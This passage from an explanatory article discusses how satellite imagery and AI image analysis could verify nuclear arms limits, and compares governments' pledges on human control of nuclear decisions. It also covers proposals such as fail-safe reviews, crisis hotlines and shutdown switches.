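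Silos are easy to find because builders have to dig large holes, usually far from cities. Morić and Korda calculate that digging an American Minuteman silo, about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. If the Chinese silos were the same size, digging 320 of them would have produced about 350,000 cubic metres. Silo designs are also similar from country to country, so analysts knew what to look for. AI could repeat this search across a whole country every few weeks, which might reveal a silo field when it has ten holes instead of 100.

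The discovery is strong evidence that no state can secretly build silos on this scale. The US government may have known about the fields already, but after 2021 other governments and the public could examine the same images. The images could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos or why it was building them. They set an upper limit on how many missiles the fields could hold, which helps restrain worst-case estimates, but they also alarmed American officials and strengthened the case for a larger US arsenal.

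### What computer vision can and cannot count

Morić and Korda propose a successor to New START that replaces inspectors with what they call cooperative technical means. Each state would actively help the other's satellites, for example by opening a silo when one passes overhead. AI would do much of the routine monitoring. At an air base, software would count and classify bombers in radar images. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a high-resolution optical satellite to read a code painted on each aircraft. They illustrate the first step with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters. A treaty would need error rates measured at many bases, including some with snow or decoys.

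| What the treaty limits | What satellites and software can count | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | Silos and new construction | Whether a closed silo holds a missile |
| Missile trucks | Trucks in the open at a base, by length and number of axles | Trucks under a roof or on patrol |
| Missile submarines | Boats in port | Boats at sea; missiles in closed tubes |
| Bombers | Aircraft, by type | Weapons inside the aircraft |
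| Warheads on missiles | Re-entry vehicles that the host uncovers | Whether each one is a warhead or a decoy |
| Warheads in storage | Traffic and new building at the site | How many warheads are inside |

Image resolution limits some of these counts. The best commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide. In one such image of a submarine with open missile tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missiles or watertight seals. A fin that distinguishes nuclear-capable B-52s from the others is about 30 centimetres long, so it fills a single pixel. Government satellites can do better. After Trump posted a classified picture of an Iranian launch site in 2019, outsiders worked out that American satellites could capture details of 10 centimetres or less. The monitored country could make counting easier by lighting its silos or putting radar reflectors in the empty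 ones, but it could also cheat with an inflatable missile.

Random checks would catch large violations much more often than small ones. Suppose a state declares 100 of its silos empty, and the other side picks ten for the state to open during a satellite pass. The table assumes that the image always shows whether a silo is full.

| Silos secretly filled | Chance that ten checks find at least one |
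|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 90% |

A single hidden missile would hardly matter between two countries with more than 1,500 deployed warheads each, but it would matter much more if both had only a few dozen. Remote checks are therefore better suited to capping today's large arsenals than to verifying deep cuts.

Satellites might also catch a state loading a missile. Loading a heavy Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and needs cranes and support vehicles, which are visible even in images with pixels a few metres wide. The monitoring state would need usable images less than 12 hours apart, or the other state could load a missile between satellite passes.

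Stored warheads are the hardest to monitor. New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 and the United States about 200. Satellite radar can help detect activity around storage sites. Analysts compare the phase of the echoes (the point in each wave's cycle) from two passes over the same ground. The phases match closely if the ground has not changed, but a truck that drives across it between passes leaves traces that weaken the match. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, to make these traces clearer. Software could then flag unusual traffic for analysts to examine, but a state could still move a few warheads undetected.

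AI creates a problem of trust that inspectors do not, because a government is unlikely to accept an accusation based on its rival's software. Commercial images would help, because the accuser could publish them for others to examine without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Biased training data could also mislead both sides. Sara Al-Sayed, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, studies how such bias might distort the reading of images of nuclear forces, according to the group's profile *Sara Al-Sayed*. She and colleagues have also used game engines and machine learning to create synthetic satellite images for a verification exercise. The group held an online event on the subject, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring*, on 26 October 2026. Such work shows growing interest, but the methods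 would need field tests before a treaty could rely on them.

The main obstacle is political. Russia rejects intrusive inspections, and China has so far refused risk-reduction talks. Morić and Korda hope that an informal arrangement would be easier to accept, and that China will become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces can survive. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) explores a related approach called demonstrative verification, in which a state shows that it is keeping a commitment although no treaty requires it to. A state can stop cooperating with either arrangement at any time, though a sudden refusal would be a warning sign.

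### Promises of human control

Nuclear-armed states have not agreed to any limit on AI in intelligence analysis. Their promises about AI mostly concern human control over nuclear weapons, and the wording varies.

| Statement | States | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
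| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Many, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | Nuclear decision-making |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| White paper, November 2025 | China | "Relevant weapons systems" |

Scharre and Depp call the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step. It was the first time China had publicly agreed with the United States on this point. Saalman notes in a survey for SIPRI (2026) that the Chinese white paper uses broader wording, which does not repeat the specific promise about nuclear use. Russia has made no comparable pledge. The commander of its land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves room for Russia to change its position.

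In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence act stating as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

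A president could keep most of these promises and still depend on AI, because a human would make the decision even if software had prepared all the evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore questions what meaningful human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has left them too little time to decide without it.

Governments could close part of this gap by defining the word "informing" in the 2022 texts, but a strict definition might rule out software they already use. Compliance would also be hard to check, because satellites can photograph silos but can't show whether a person or a program wrote a briefing.

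Some governments dislike the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without these weapons worry that promising such control could make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

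### Fail-safe reviews and other proposals

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that include AI, because AI now supports intelligence analysis and decision-making well outside the launch system. Such a review could trace each AI-generated assessment that might reach a leader and work out what would happen if it were wrong and whether anyone would notice.

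A government can review its own AI systems without trusting a rival or revealing secrets. The main limitation is that the rival gets no proof that anything has improved. Reviewers would also need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that few people do. Software can also change soon after a review. Requiring new tests after significant updates would help, though it would slow the repair of known faults.

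Su and colleagues suggest several further measures:

- **Crisis hotlines.** Governments could set up direct lines for incidents that involve AI, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear crises in 1963 and for cyber incidents in 2013. A call could clear up a false report within minutes, provided that the other side answers and the caller believes what it says. Fake videos spread during the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, so leaders would also need a way to confirm who is speaking.
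- **Rules of behaviour.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Similar rules could cover uncrewed vessels that approach missile submarines. Violations of such rules are easier to see than software, but a navy might have to reveal where its submarine was in order to complain.
- **A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons.** No such system is thought to be in service, so a ban would cost little now. It would have to cover drones that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which would make it harder to negotiate, and it would not affect intelligence software.
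- **Testing standards and shutdown switches.** States could require stricter tests for AI near nuclear systems and a way to turn it off. A switch is useful only if crews can still do the job by hand, so they would have to practise without the software.

These measures do not require a treaty, so governments could start on them while relations are poor. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They could use that dialogue to discuss which assessments a person must check against the original data before a leader sees them.
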